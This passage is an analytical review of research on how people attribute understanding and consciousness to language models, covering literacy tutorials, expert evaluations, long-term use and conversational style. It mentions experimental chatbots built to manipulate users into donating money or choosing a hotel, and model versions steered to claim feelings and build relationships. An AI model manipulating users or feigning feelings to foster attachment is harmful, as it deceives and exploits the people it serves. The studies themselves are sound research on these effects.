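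Technical training doesn't rule out strong attributions. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, he also sought legal representation for it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) treats technically trained users and users with low AI literacy as separate types of user who may attribute consciousness to chatbots. But Lemoine is only one engineer, and he became famous because almost none of his colleagues agreed with him.

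### Lessons in how models work

The philosophical paper on innocent attributions also describes a hypothetical new user who still believes a chatbot is conscious after an expert has told them it isn't. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, earlier research found that people continue to attribute minds to systems even when researchers tell them the systems are artificial. But being told is a very weak form of instruction. Searle's prediction was about people who learn how the machine works, so a test of it has to teach them that.

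In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial in which people play the part of a model in training. They first guess the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally choose whichever of two acceptable answers earns the higher reward. A score shows how well their training is going. The researchers randomly assigned US adults to this tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI, and analysed results from 274 of them.

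The tutorial group rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 in the video group. The difference is a little over half a standard deviation, which is respectable for such a short lesson. But these were self-ratings, not test scores, so the tutorial may have increased people's confidence more than their knowledge.

Trust in AI fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale in the tutorial group and by 0.37 in the video group, a difference that was not significant. Because trust also fell in the video group, learning how LLMs work may not explain the whole fall in the tutorial group. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell in both groups because both lessons discussed AI's limitations.

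Participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them for no particular reason, or steered them towards a certain hotel. The tutorial reduced the odds that the chatbot would succeed by 42%. For example, if the chatbot had persuaded half the video group, it would have persuaded about 37% of the tutorial group. The confidence interval runs from a 4% reduction to a 65% one, so the true effect could be much larger or close to nothing. The tutorial also included examples of manipulation, and participants practised writing persuasive messages themselves. They may therefore have resisted the chatbot mainly because they recognised the manipulation, rather than because they had learned about next-word prediction.

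Among people who used the hotel chatbot, the tutorial group rated it higher for ethical qualities such as truthfulness and respect (5.57 out of 7, compared with 4.88), which runs against the idea that people think less of a machine once they know how it works. This result shouldn't carry much weight, because it appeared with only one of the three chatbots and is a judgment about conduct rather than understanding. All of these measurements came right after the lesson, so they can't show whether its effects would last until the following week.

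The experiment's reported results don't show whether the tutorial changed how much understanding people attribute to LLMs. Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of interactive tutorials, with 605 participants, but measured how well people learned concepts such as fairness and bias in language models. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* did measure attributions, and one of its videos presented LLMs as machines, but the videos were designed to vary the message about LLMs, not how much people knew.

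A lesson can also teach people which answer the teacher wants. *Climate-control ChatGPT for EFL writing and AI literacy* describes a course that repeatedly asked learners of English what evidence they would need before attributing consciousness, suffering or moral standing to ChatGPT. It reports that learners became better at distinguishing fluent output from consciousness. But it also groups saying that ChatGPT "understands" with saying that it "feels" or "deserves respect like a person", as language that could blur the line between computation and moral standing. On an ability-based account of understanding, ChatGPT could understand English without feeling anything or deserving respect like a person. If learners stop writing that ChatGPT understands English after such a course, they may have changed their minds or learned not to use the word in front of this teacher.

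### Should knowing the mechanism lower attribution?

The argument that technical knowledge should reduce attributions of understanding is popular among AI experts. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who called an LLM "just a statistical algorithm" that doesn't think, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who compared these systems to autocomplete. The reasoning is roughly that we can fully explain what an LLM does through matrix multiplication and next-word prediction, without referring to understanding, so we have no reason to think it understands anything. Critics call this position "justaism".

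The usual reply uses a distinction from David Marr, who studied vision in the 1970s and argued that we need to describe an information-processing system at three levels. For the human sense of temperature, they are:

1. the purpose, which is to detect whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold
2. the procedure, which compares the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive nerve cells
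3. the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as the skin, the spinal cord and the brain

These descriptions can be true together. Nobody thinks that a complete account of the nerve cells would show that people can't tell hot from cold. Likewise, a neuroscientist who could explain every word of a physics lecture by neurons firing would not have shown that the lecturer doesn't understand physics. If the argument from mechanism showed that LLMs don't understand, it would seem to show that people don't either.

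Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts that next-word prediction accurately describes the mechanism, but thinks people go wrong when they treat it as a limit on what a whole system can do. For example, GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. A sceptic can fairly answer that the databases supplied the facts. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the higher score belongs to an embedded system, and doesn't show that the model inside it understands genomics.

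The reply from levels only removes an objection. A thermostat also has a purpose, a procedure and physical parts, but hardly anyone concludes it understands the weather. People who think LLMs understand still need a positive reason, such as what LLMs can do or what researchers find inside them.

Some mental concepts are an exception because they depend on how a system is built. About 4% of people report that they have no mental imagery. They can still do tasks that others solve by picturing a rotating object, and we say that they do so without images, not that they must have images of some other kind. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls such concepts deep, with nausea as another example. It calls concepts such as belief shallow, meaning that we can apply them without caring much about how the system is built. English speakers treat "swim" as deep and "fly" as shallow, so they say that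 aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim.

Whether "understand" is deep or shallow depends on the account of understanding. On an ability-based account it is shallow, and learning how an LLM works should change our judgment only if it shows that the LLM's abilities are narrower than they looked, for example because the test questions were in its training data. On a model-based account it is fairly deep, so the mechanism matters a great deal. The relevant part of the mechanism is the representations the LLM forms, and we can't tell what those are just from knowing that it was trained to predict the next word. The Othello model, for example, was trained only to predict moves, but it still represented the state of the board.

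A better argument for expecting technical knowledge to lower attributions concerns what chatbots say about themselves. LLMs learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their thoughts and feelings, so an LLM would produce sentences like "I understand how you feel" whether or not it understood anything. Anyone who learns this should give such sentences less weight as evidence of understanding, but has no reason to give less weight to a correct solution to a new physics problem.

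NLP researchers in 2022 all knew roughly how language models worked but split almost evenly over whether they could understand language, so knowing the mechanism doesn't settle the question in practice. What people learn about the mechanism may matter more than how much they learn. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a lesson on next-word prediction, a lesson on the Othello result, or a lesson of the same length on the history of computing. They would test what people had learned, then ask whether a named chatbot understands a named subject, both that day and a month later. The first two lessons would both increase AI literacy, so if one lowered attributions of understanding and the other raised them, a study that measured knowledge only by literacy scores could find no effect.

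### Specialists questioning AI in their own field

People who know a subject can judge whether an AI system's answers about it are right, which AI engineers mostly cannot. For *Credible Without Credit* (2023), Peskoff and Stewart asked ten specialists, in fields from toxicology to ballroom dancing, to write ten questions each about their own field. The specialists then rated the answers from ChatGPT and YouChat, a chatbot built for search.

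The ten specialists found the answers consistently coherent, with an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, but accuracy was uneven. Of the 200 answers, 111 received one of the top two accuracy ratings and 38 received one of the bottom two. Seven specialists gave at least one answer the lowest rating. In one case, YouChat described the wrong kind of waltz.

Peskoff and Stewart conclude that non-specialists would struggle to tell good answers from bad, because both are equally well written. This is plausible, but they didn't ask any non-specialists. The specialists' own opinions were mixed. Seven of the ten would recommend the chatbots for general questions about their field, slightly more than would recommend Wikipedia, but only three would recommend ChatGPT for professional use and none would recommend YouChat. The ratings also depended on personal standards. The opera expert asked whether Maria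 Callas was American, and gave "No" the lowest accuracy score and "Yes" the second lowest.

Both chatbots are now long out of date. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1, a newer model, 11 basic questions about gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, which describes the strength of the electromagnetic force. Two physicists marked every answer out of ten for correctness, giving marks between 6 and 10, with an average of about 7.9.

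The team then gave the same model ten papers on each topic from viXra, a website that hosts fringe science, and told it to treat them as authoritative. Its answers were as fluent as before, but their marks ranged from 0 to 2. Its answers now included the claim that gravitational waves are oscillations of the quantum vacuum, not ripples in spacetime. The non-physicists on the team write that they could not have told the two sets of answers apart without help.

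The result shows that the specialists could detect bad physics and that fluency doesn't guarantee good physics. It doesn't show that a system so easily led astray never understood physics, because a physicist who had to answer as if those papers were authoritative would also say strange things about the quantum vacuum. Whether the original model understood gravitational waves is a separate question, which nobody asked the physicists.

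Harder questions tell us more about the model's abilities. Harry Collins is a sociologist who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and has twice passed as one in tests. He asked several LLMs to write up a supposed discovery by LIGO, an American gravitational-wave observatory. It involved a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and the story contains two mistakes:

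- A neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. Only one or two of the LLMs noticed.
- A system with such a heavy black hole would produce waves at too low a frequency for LIGO to identify. None of the LLMs noticed.

On an ability-based account, these failures count against the claim that the LLMs understood gravitational-wave astronomy, since the ability didn't extend to an unusual case. But Collins had asked them to write a paper, not to check the facts, so some may have gone along with a premise they would have rejected if asked about it directly. Collins and colleagues also describe their work as a demonstration and say it is the job of AI's critics to produce as many such demonstrations as possible. Critics who look for failures will find more of them than an average user would, so their questions are useful for finding an LLM's limits but not for estimating how often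 it is wrong.

### Comparing specialists with novices

Neither study can show whether subject expertise changes attributions of understanding. The specialists rated accuracy or correctness, nobody rated understanding, and no group of novices judged the same answers. The closest thing to a novice's opinion is the remark by Collins's non-physicist co-authors, who already knew which answers came from the fringe papers. The remark is also a little hard to believe of Collins himself, who has often fooled physicists. With ten specialists in one study and two in the other, the samples are too small to show what specialists in general think.

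Subject expertise could widen the gap between ratings for good and bad answers without changing the average, so specialists won't necessarily attribute less understanding to an AI than novices do. A specialist can see the error in a wrong answer and may rate the AI's understanding lower because of it. They can also confirm that an answer is right, while a novice has to take it on trust and may give a more cautious rating.

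To test the effect of subject expertise, researchers could recruit a few hundred physicists and a few hundred doctors and have all of them judge the same answers about physics and medicine. Each participant would be a specialist on half of the answers and a novice on the other half, so researchers could compare each person's ratings in one field with their ratings in the other. A comparison between physicists and the general public would be harder to interpret, because the two groups also differ in education, income and familiarity with AI.

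All the answers should come from one named AI and be similar in length and style, but half should contain an error that a specialist would catch. For each answer, participants would say whether it is correct and how well the AI seems to understand the topic. If expertise affects these judgments by exposing errors, the physicists should rate the AI's understanding lower on the flawed physics answers but not on the flawed medical ones, and the doctors should do the reverse. Physicists who caught an error and still said the AI understood the topic would be especially worth interviewing, since they evidently don't think understanding requires getting everything right.

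Researchers can't randomly assign people to become physicists, but they can randomly choose who is told what a physicist would notice. Half of the doctors could see a physicist's short note on each physics answer, pointing out the error or confirming that there is none. If their ratings then moved close to the physicists' ratings, the specialists' judgments would mostly depend on knowing which answers were wrong. If a large gap remained, it would have to come from something a short note can't convey, such as a sense of which mistakes a competent colleague might make and which ones only someone with no grasp of the subject would make.

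## Testing the effect of use: whether experience with AI changes the judgment

Someone may have talked to an LLM every day for a year without ever taking a lesson on LLMs or being able to spot their errors in physics. Heavier use tends to go with stronger attributions. In Colombatto and Fleming's 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. The pattern also holds for understanding, as the heaviest users of AI companionship were far more likely than the lightest to say that AI understands them as a person.

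In the University of Waterloo's press release on the 2023 survey, Colombatto said the results show how a conversation alone can lead us to see a mind in something very unlike us. That may well be true, but the survey can't show it, because the participants chose how much to use ChatGPT.

### Three explanations for one correlation

Using a chatbot may make people more likely to attribute understanding to it, since every good answer is a reason to think better of it. Attributing understanding may also encourage use, because people who think a chatbot understands them have more reason to talk to it. Or a separate trait, such as a wish for company, may lead people both to use chatbots and to see minds in them.

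The third explanation can produce the correlation even if use has no effect on anyone. Suppose that half of 1,000 people badly want company and half don't. Of those who want company, 80% use a chatbot often and 60% think it understands them. For everyone else, both figures are 20%. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Invented example | Frequent users who say it understands them | Other people who say it understands them |
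|---|---|---|
| Want company | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Don't want company | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Everyone | 260 of 500 (52%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |

Attribution of understanding is 24 points higher among frequent users, even though using the chatbot hasn't changed anyone's judgment. The gap disappears within each row, where people have the same wish for company, but a researcher can only make that comparison after measuring that wish.

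Age could play the same role in real surveys. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that younger adults in the UK were more likely to have used AI for companionship or emotional support. Younger Americans are also more likely to say that some AI is sentient.

The explanations can also reinforce each other. Someone who suspects that a chatbot has feelings will probably ask it about them, and will then read more about its feelings than someone who asks it for recipes.

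The original correlation also looked different a year later. In their 2024 survey, Colombatto and colleagues asked how often people used chatbots, digital assistants such as Siri, and companion apps such as Replika, on an eight-level scale from "never" to "more than once a day", and analysed all three together. Each step up in companion app use was associated with a consciousness rating for ChatGPT that was 4.5 points higher out of 100, or about 32 points higher for people who used the apps more than once a day than for those who never did. Each step up in chatbot use was associated with a rating only 0.3 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

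This is odd if people learn what ChatGPT is like by using it, because they were rating ChatGPT, not Replika. People may generalise from their companion to other AI, or people who already see minds in machines may be more likely to download companion apps. Careless answers could also contribute, because random clicking tends to inflate both the reported use of rarely used apps and the consciousness ratings.

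### Reading a few answers

To test whether using AI changes people's judgments, researchers have to give participants that experience. The best-known result comes from a 2023 preprint, *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT*. Colombatto and colleagues cite it as evidence that reading as few as three answers increases the mental capacities people attribute to an LLM.

The same team later published *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026). A column by one of the researchers, reposted on QOSHE as *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), describes four experiments with LLMs including ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Participants rated the systems' intelligence (how much they could think, plan and act) and experience (how much they could feel). Some read short examples of a chatbot's answers, while others talked to it. Exposure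 raised intelligence ratings and, in some cases, experience ratings.

Reading examples sometimes raised the ratings more than a live conversation did. The column suggests that many people who talked to the chatbot asked it factual questions, as they would a search engine, and so never saw it be funny or inventive. The researchers' examples showed a wider range of abilities. The effect of exposure in such an experiment therefore depends partly on which examples the researcher chooses, and three duller answers might have had no effect.

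Replications of this work should include a control group that reads three answers by a human, or three paragraphs about something else, before rating the LLM. People who rate the same LLM twice within a few minutes may guess that the researcher expects the second rating to differ.

*Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, a 2024 study by Jacobs and colleagues, examined how exposure to AI changes people's view of human minds. According to a summary by pilyoung, 133 people rated their own capacities to act and to feel, and how unique these capacities are to humans, before and after reading examples of ChatGPT answering difficult questions. Afterwards, they rated their own minds more highly but thought the capacities less uniquely human.

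The second result doesn't show that people attributed more to ChatGPT. A capacity becomes less unique to humans when something else has it, but the ratings didn't measure who or what else people thought had it. The rise in self-ratings is harder to explain. Perhaps seeing a machine do something clever leads people to remind themselves of their own intelligence.

In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) worries about a different reaction, in which people hear LLMs speak like humans and conclude that humans think like LLMs. Capraro acknowledges that no direct evidence yet shows how common this is. The participants in the 2024 study gave their own minds more credit after reading ChatGPT's answers, which would be unexpected if they had begun to see themselves as text predictors.

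### Several weeks of conversation

A rise measured a minute after people read three answers might fade within days. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) therefore followed 149 people for five weeks. They asked 89 of them to spend at least ten minutes a day talking to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about personal matters, such as stress at work or a close relationship. The other 60 used AI and the internet as usual.

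The closest weekly measure of whether people thought the AI understood was a scale of perceived empathy, which also covers emotional responsiveness and trust. Empathy ratings rose by 35% from their starting level in the active group and by 9% in the other group. Adjusted for starting ratings, the gap between the groups was about half a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of how humanlike the AI was rose by 23% and 8%, respectively, but that difference could be due to chance.

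Part of the gap in empathy may arise because the active group rated the chatbot they had been assigned, whereas the comparison group rated AI in general. About a quarter of participants also dropped out, and people who found the daily conversations pointless had more reason to leave than people who enjoyed them.

Kirk and colleagues ran a much larger trial that seems to show the opposite. They asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person got one of five versions of the same LLM, which the researchers had made by adjusting the model's internal activity. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship.

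Every week, participants rated how connected they felt to the AI, how understood they felt by it, and how aware they thought it was of their thoughts and feelings. The combined score fell by 1.7 points per week on a 100-point scale, or about five points between the first weekly survey and the last. It fell faster for the relationship-seeking versions, although these still scored about ten points higher on average than the cold ones. Ratings of the AI's helpfulness held steady, so boredom with the questionnaire probably doesn't explain the decline.

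The two studies' results may differ partly because they began measuring at different times. Chandra and colleagues took their first ratings before the daily conversations started, while Kirk and colleagues took theirs a week in. People may feel surprisingly well understood at first and then slowly less so. Some of Chandra and colleagues' participants said they had expected little or no emotional intelligence from a chatbot, so the first week could easily have impressed them. The gap between the two groups in that study also didn't grow measurably after the first week.

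People's interest in an older chatbot also seems to have faded with use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes an earlier study in which 118 people had seven short conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. The participants liked it less over time and told it less about themselves.

People can grow more attached to an AI while attributing less understanding to it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the sadness people felt when conversations ended rose by 1.9 points a week, mostly because of the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. A researcher who took that sadness as a sign that people felt understood would have wrongly reported that they felt more understood over time, when they felt less so.

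### A month of use and belief in consciousness

Kirk and colleagues also asked about consciousness, but only at the end of the month. People who had talked to a relationship-seeking version rated AI 11 points higher for *seeming* conscious than did people who had talked to a cold version. On questions about whether AI really is conscious, has emotions and feels pleasure or pain, the difference was 4.9 points. Most participants still didn't believe AI is conscious.

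Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that the kind of AI people talk to affects what they believe. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the amount of use, since both groups talked to an AI for a month. Without ratings from the start, nobody can tell whether the warm versions raised belief or the cold ones lowered it.

A separate sample of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. The relationship-seeking versions made no significant difference to their beliefs about real consciousness (0.9 points). Kirk and colleagues conclude that only repeated conversations change what people believe about AI in general. But a single conversation could also have had an effect that faded within the month, which would fit the experiments that found a rise immediately after exposure. Asking half of the sample on the first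 day would have distinguished between these explanations.

The topic of conversation also mattered, even with the same AI. Participants assigned to personal and emotional topics rated AI 5.4 points higher for seeming conscious than those assigned to debates about UK policy. They also scored 3.5 points higher on feeling understood.

This could be why companion apps and general chatbots gave such different results in the 2024 survey. Daily work is the most neglected kind of experience in this research. Policy debates are only a rough substitute, since an accountant who checks an LLM's spreadsheets every day learns something about its abilities that they couldn't learn from a conversation about rail subsidies.

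### People who use the same chatbot equally

Guingrich and Graziano's own experiment provides the best support for the third explanation. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated their chatbot or game on 22 items about feeling, planning, consciousness and human likeness. One item, whether Replika has "an understanding that I am conscious", came close to measuring whether participants thought it understood them.

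Before participants knew which task they would get, the researchers measured how much each person wanted company, support and someone to talk to. In the Replika group, those who wanted these things more went on to attribute more humanlike qualities to the chatbot (a correlation of 0.40). Everyone in the group was told to chat for the same minimum time each day, so this link is unlikely to exist just because people who want company use chatbots more. The word-game players also attributed some humanlike qualities to their games, but this had almost no correlation with how much they wanted company (0.07).

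People's opinions of AI on the first day also predicted their later ratings of Replika. With 29 possible predictors and only 78 people in the group, some of these links could be due to chance, but the wish for company and general attitudes to AI remained predictors under two methods of analysis. Guingrich and Graziano also note that people who seek out companion chatbots often say they want to connect with someone. If so, the same wish leads people both to use chatbots and to see more in them, as in the invented table.

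Loneliness, however, which people can feel without wanting to talk to anyone, didn't predict the ratings (0.03). But the researchers averaged all 22 items, which could hide a link with only some of them. Jacobs's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, reports that loneliness predicted attributions of feeling to LLMs, depending on people's previous exposure, but not attributions of thinking and planning.

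The experiment can't show whether attribution rose or fell with use. Participants couldn't rate Replika on the first day because they hadn't used it, and the published analyses don't test for a change between day 7 and day 21. Use may also affect the third trait, the desire for company. The Replika group wanted company more than the word-game group on days 7 and 14, though the two groups didn't differ at the start or the end.

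An existing relationship with an AI companion carries over to how people judge new systems. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited users of Replika and Character.ai to chat once a week with a plain new chatbot. People's ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of the new chatbot. The two sets of ratings differed at first but began to converge in the third week.

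People may gradually come to treat any chatbot like the one they know, or those who took to the new chatbot may have been more likely to stay in the study, since 110 people completed the first week and only 84 the fourth. The study also had no randomly assigned comparison group. Researchers should ask participants about their use of AI companions before an experiment begins, because a "first conversation" means something different to a person who has been talking to Replika for two years.

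None of these studies directly tests whether attribution encourages use, because the researchers decided how much people should use the AI. Guingrich and Graziano asked who carried on four weeks after the experiment. Only 14 of the 65 Replika users who replied had done so, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. Researchers could check whether the 14 had given Replika higher ratings than the 51 who stopped, but with so few people they could detect only a large difference. In a stronger test, researchers would randomly assign people a reason to attribute more or less to a chatbot, then let them choose whether to use it.

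### Seeing the system fail

People who use an AI also see its mistakes, which should make them attribute less understanding to it if they judge understanding by ability. The main evidence comes from a task in which Colombatto and colleagues gave people advice on country populations, supposedly from ChatGPT, and it shows almost no effect. The advice was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Yet people who rated ChatGPT's intelligence after the task gave it 60.3 out of 100, compared with 58.5 from people who rated it before. Those who happened to get worse advice didn't rate it lower either.

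But the participants had little chance of noticing the errors. They didn't see the right answers during the task, and their own answers were right only 63% of the time. When ChatGPT seemed to disagree with them about Colombia and Germany, they couldn't tell who was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that receiving bad advice needn't lower attribution, but it provides little evidence about what happens when people recognise that the advice is bad. Colombatto and colleagues say that they hadn't designed the task to detect such learning, and that effects might appear over longer periods or when mistakes had consequences for people.

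A disappointing result can also have causes other than poor understanding. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, people played a repeated game for money with a human, a robot or a computer, and earned less than they expected. When players lowered their rating of a human partner's capacity to plan and act, they tended to blame that partner more. No such link appeared for the computer. A partner can cost someone money by playing badly or by playing selfishly, and a selfish partner may understand the game well.

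No one knows how long the effect of a recognised error lasts. The studies that ran for several weeks were long enough to find out, but none of them deliberately varied the number of mistakes. A researcher could plant a clear error in a chatbot's answers, point it out to half of the participants, and ask all of them how well the chatbot understands the subject. The participants would rate it again a week later, after seeing it give another 20 correct answers. They should also rate how well it understands English, because a mistake about Colombia's population gives them much more reason to doubt its geography than its grammar.

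### Why the public trend can't settle it

If use raised attribution, we might expect ratings to rise as chatbots spread. Results from the available surveys are mixed. Ratings of AI's mental capacities rose in AIMS, and so did the share of LLM users in Elon's surveys who thought AI was smarter than they were, but the share of respondents who rated ChatGPT's consciousness above the lowest option fell between Colombatto's two samples. The questions and the kinds of sample differed across all three, so the results can't be combined into a single trend.

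Even a survey that never changed its wording could not easily isolate the effect of use, because the systems change while keeping the same name. Kirk and colleagues had an LLM score the answers of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and the scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The models also became far more capable. A person who rates ChatGPT higher in 2026 than in 2023 may have changed their judgment through three years of use, or may be rating a better and friendlier chatbot.

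Surveys of users have a further problem, because who uses the chatbot changes over time. In the invented table, 52% of frequent users said the chatbot understood them. If everyone else then started using it and nobody changed their mind, the share among users would drop to 40% (400 of 1,000). A newspaper could report that people were becoming less convinced that the chatbot understood them, when the drop came entirely from new users who were less likely to think so in the first place.

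Following the same people for several years would solve the problem of changing users, but researchers would also need a model that stays the same. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight LLM, such as the Llama model in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Each year, a team could give that model to one group of new participants and the latest model to another, and ask both groups the same questions. If ratings of the old model rose, the people must have changed. Ratings might equally fall, because an LLM that seemed to understand a great deal in 2024 may seem to understand less to people who are used to its successors.

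## Testing the effect of what AI says and how it is described

How an LLM talks and how it is described could each change how much understanding people attribute to it, even if its abilities stayed the same. A new LLM may talk differently from an old one, for example, and the same LLM may be described as a program or as a friend. Researchers can test these effects by randomly assigning people to different versions of a conversation or description. Most such experiments have measured how humanlike, intelligent, conscious or emotional the AI seemed, not whether people thought it understood anything.

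### A more humanlike style of conversation

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries chat with versions of GPT-4o that differed in presentation and sociability. For presentation, the chatbot either had a name, a human emoji, a casual tone, and replies that varied in speed and length, or had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral, uniform replies. For sociability, it either was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, or kept to the facts and the task.

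On a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike, the humanlike presentation alone raised ratings by 0.20 points, sociability alone by 0.18, and the two together by 0.39, so the effects seem to be additive. But the combined increase is only about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest given how many changes the researchers made to the chatbot at once.

The full redesign raised seven of the ten ratings in the survey but had no significant effect on how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was. Intelligence ratings may have had little room to rise, because in an earlier study by the same team, 90% of 1,100 people in ten countries rated the chatbot as at least somewhat intelligent after talking to it for about four minutes. A harder question, such as how well the chatbot understands a specific subject, would leave more room for differences.

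In the earlier study, 75% of participants also rated the chatbot as conscious, although the researchers had instructed it not to pretend to be human or claim human characteristics. People evidently may call an AI conscious even if it doesn't say it has a mind. In the 2024 US survey of ChatGPT, most people leaned toward saying it was not conscious. But participants in the earlier study had just talked with the chatbot, most lived outside the United States, and some may have taken "conscious" to mean awake.

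Participants also explained in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether it understood their perspective, and 23% its speed. Only 9% mentioned intelligence, and almost nobody mentioned consciousness. So people often consider understanding when they judge whether a chatbot seems human, even without being asked about it. The 24% includes people who complained that the chatbot didn't understand them, so it measures how much the topic matters to people, not how many felt understood.

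*The Embodied Hijack* offers an evolutionary explanation for why the flow of conversation matters so much. Until recently, anything that could hold a fluent conversation was a living creature, so the paper predicts that fluent, responsive systems will seem to have minds even to people who believe the systems have none. The paper presents no new data, but it cites research in which babies who couldn't yet talk treated objects that looked nothing like humans as agents, provided the objects took turns as if in conversation.

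*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* found that fluent passages seemed more conscious to one group of adult readers and less conscious to another. A cleaner test of fluency would give all participants the same correct answer about physics, written smoothly for half of them and clumsily for the rest. Participants would rate how well the AI understands physics and how well it understands English. Clumsy prose is a reason to doubt the AI's English but hardly its physics, so if it lowered both ratings equally, people would be judging the AI's understanding of physics by its writing style.

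A chatbot's tone can affect how competent people think it is. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), 360 people talked about charitable giving with one of eight chatbots, which were either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. People found the pessimistic chatbots less competent and less trustworthy, but tended to donate more after talking to them.

### Talk about feelings

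When an AI talks about its own feelings, people attribute a greater capacity for experience to it. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, wrote three versions of a counselling session in which an AI called Cure gave the same information about problems such as academic stress. Cure presented the information as plain fact, as something another person had gone through, or as a painful experience of its own. In a side study, 41 adults read all three versions and rated Cure's capacity for experience at 3.24, 3.78 and 4.34 out of 7, respectively.

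The 1.1-point rise is about 0.9 standard deviations, far more than Schimmelpfennig and colleagues got from redesigning a whole chatbot. However, each person read all three versions and could easily see what had changed, which probably made the effect larger. Some may also have rated Cure as a character, just as a reader can agree that Hamlet is unhappy without believing he exists.

The main experiment avoided the first problem by giving each of 193 Korean students only one version. After the session, Jang and colleagues asked the students how humanlike, lifelike and conscious Cure seemed, but didn't ask about its capacity for experience. Students gave higher ratings when Cure passed on someone else's painful experience than when it gave only facts. When Cure claimed the experience as its own, the ratings were not significantly higher than for facts alone.

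Cure's picture also mattered. Half of the students saw a photograph of a woman and half saw a faceless robot, and students rated the robot as more humanlike. Students who saw the robot felt closest to Cure when it passed on someone else's experience, while those who saw the photograph generally felt closer the more Cure disclosed. The peak in closeness for the robot calls for some caution because the researchers had removed 21 people with suspicious responses from the group in which it appeared.

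Displays of knowledge may make an AI seem less conscious. In *Identifying Features*, 123 people in South Korea rated how conscious the LLM Claude 3 Opus seemed in 99 passages it wrote. The researchers scored each passage on eight features and analyzed which features predicted each person's ratings. The features predicted the ratings better than chance for 82 people. The most common positive predictors were the model's reflection on its own states (39 people) and expressions of emotion (35 people). Knowledge was the most common negative predictor (39 people).

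The researchers didn't vary these features independently, so the passages may also have differed in subject. A passage containing a lot of knowledge is probably about a subject such as history or chemistry, while one about inner states is about Claude itself. But if displaying knowledge does make an AI seem less conscious, that is another reason not to use judgments of consciousness as a substitute for judgments of understanding, since an impressive explanation of chemistry could easily make people think that Claude understands chemistry.

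At the end of the survey, 46% of these readers rated the likelihood that Claude 3 Opus was conscious at 4 or 5 out of 5. By then they had judged its consciousness 99 times. Without a comparison group that answered this question first, we can't tell how much the reading influenced them.

Claims about feelings may also partly explain why the relationship-seeking versions in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial made AI seem more conscious, but those versions differed from the cold ones in other ways.

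### Voice, displayed reasoning and denials

None of these experiments gave the AI a voice, showed people its reasoning or had it deny having a mind. A voice is a strong human cue, but it might not raise attributions, since Cure seemed less humanlike with a human face, which is also a strong cue. To test this, researchers would need to have the same AI speak the same words to some participants and write them to others.

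Many LLMs now show reasoning steps before they answer. Sound steps might raise ratings on the intelligence dimension because they suggest that the AI worked out the answer rather than remembered it. On a model-based account, though, the steps are good evidence of understanding only if they reflect what happened inside the LLM. To find out what people respond to, researchers could show them the same correct answer with no steps, with sound steps, or with equally long steps that don't support the answer. If both kinds of steps raised ratings equally, people would be reacting to the appearance of effort rather than the quality of the reasoning.

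People may judge an AI's denial of understanding differently from a claim to understand. Developers can train an LLM to say either "I understand you" or "I don't really understand anything", so neither sentence should count as strong evidence that it does or doesn't understand. Yet people might believe the denial because it sounds modest, or even take the modesty as a sign of a mind. An experiment could test this by ending identical conversations with the question "Do you understand me?" The AI would answer yes to one group, no to another and that it isn't sure to a third. A fourth group would have the conversation without the question.

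### Machines, tools or companions

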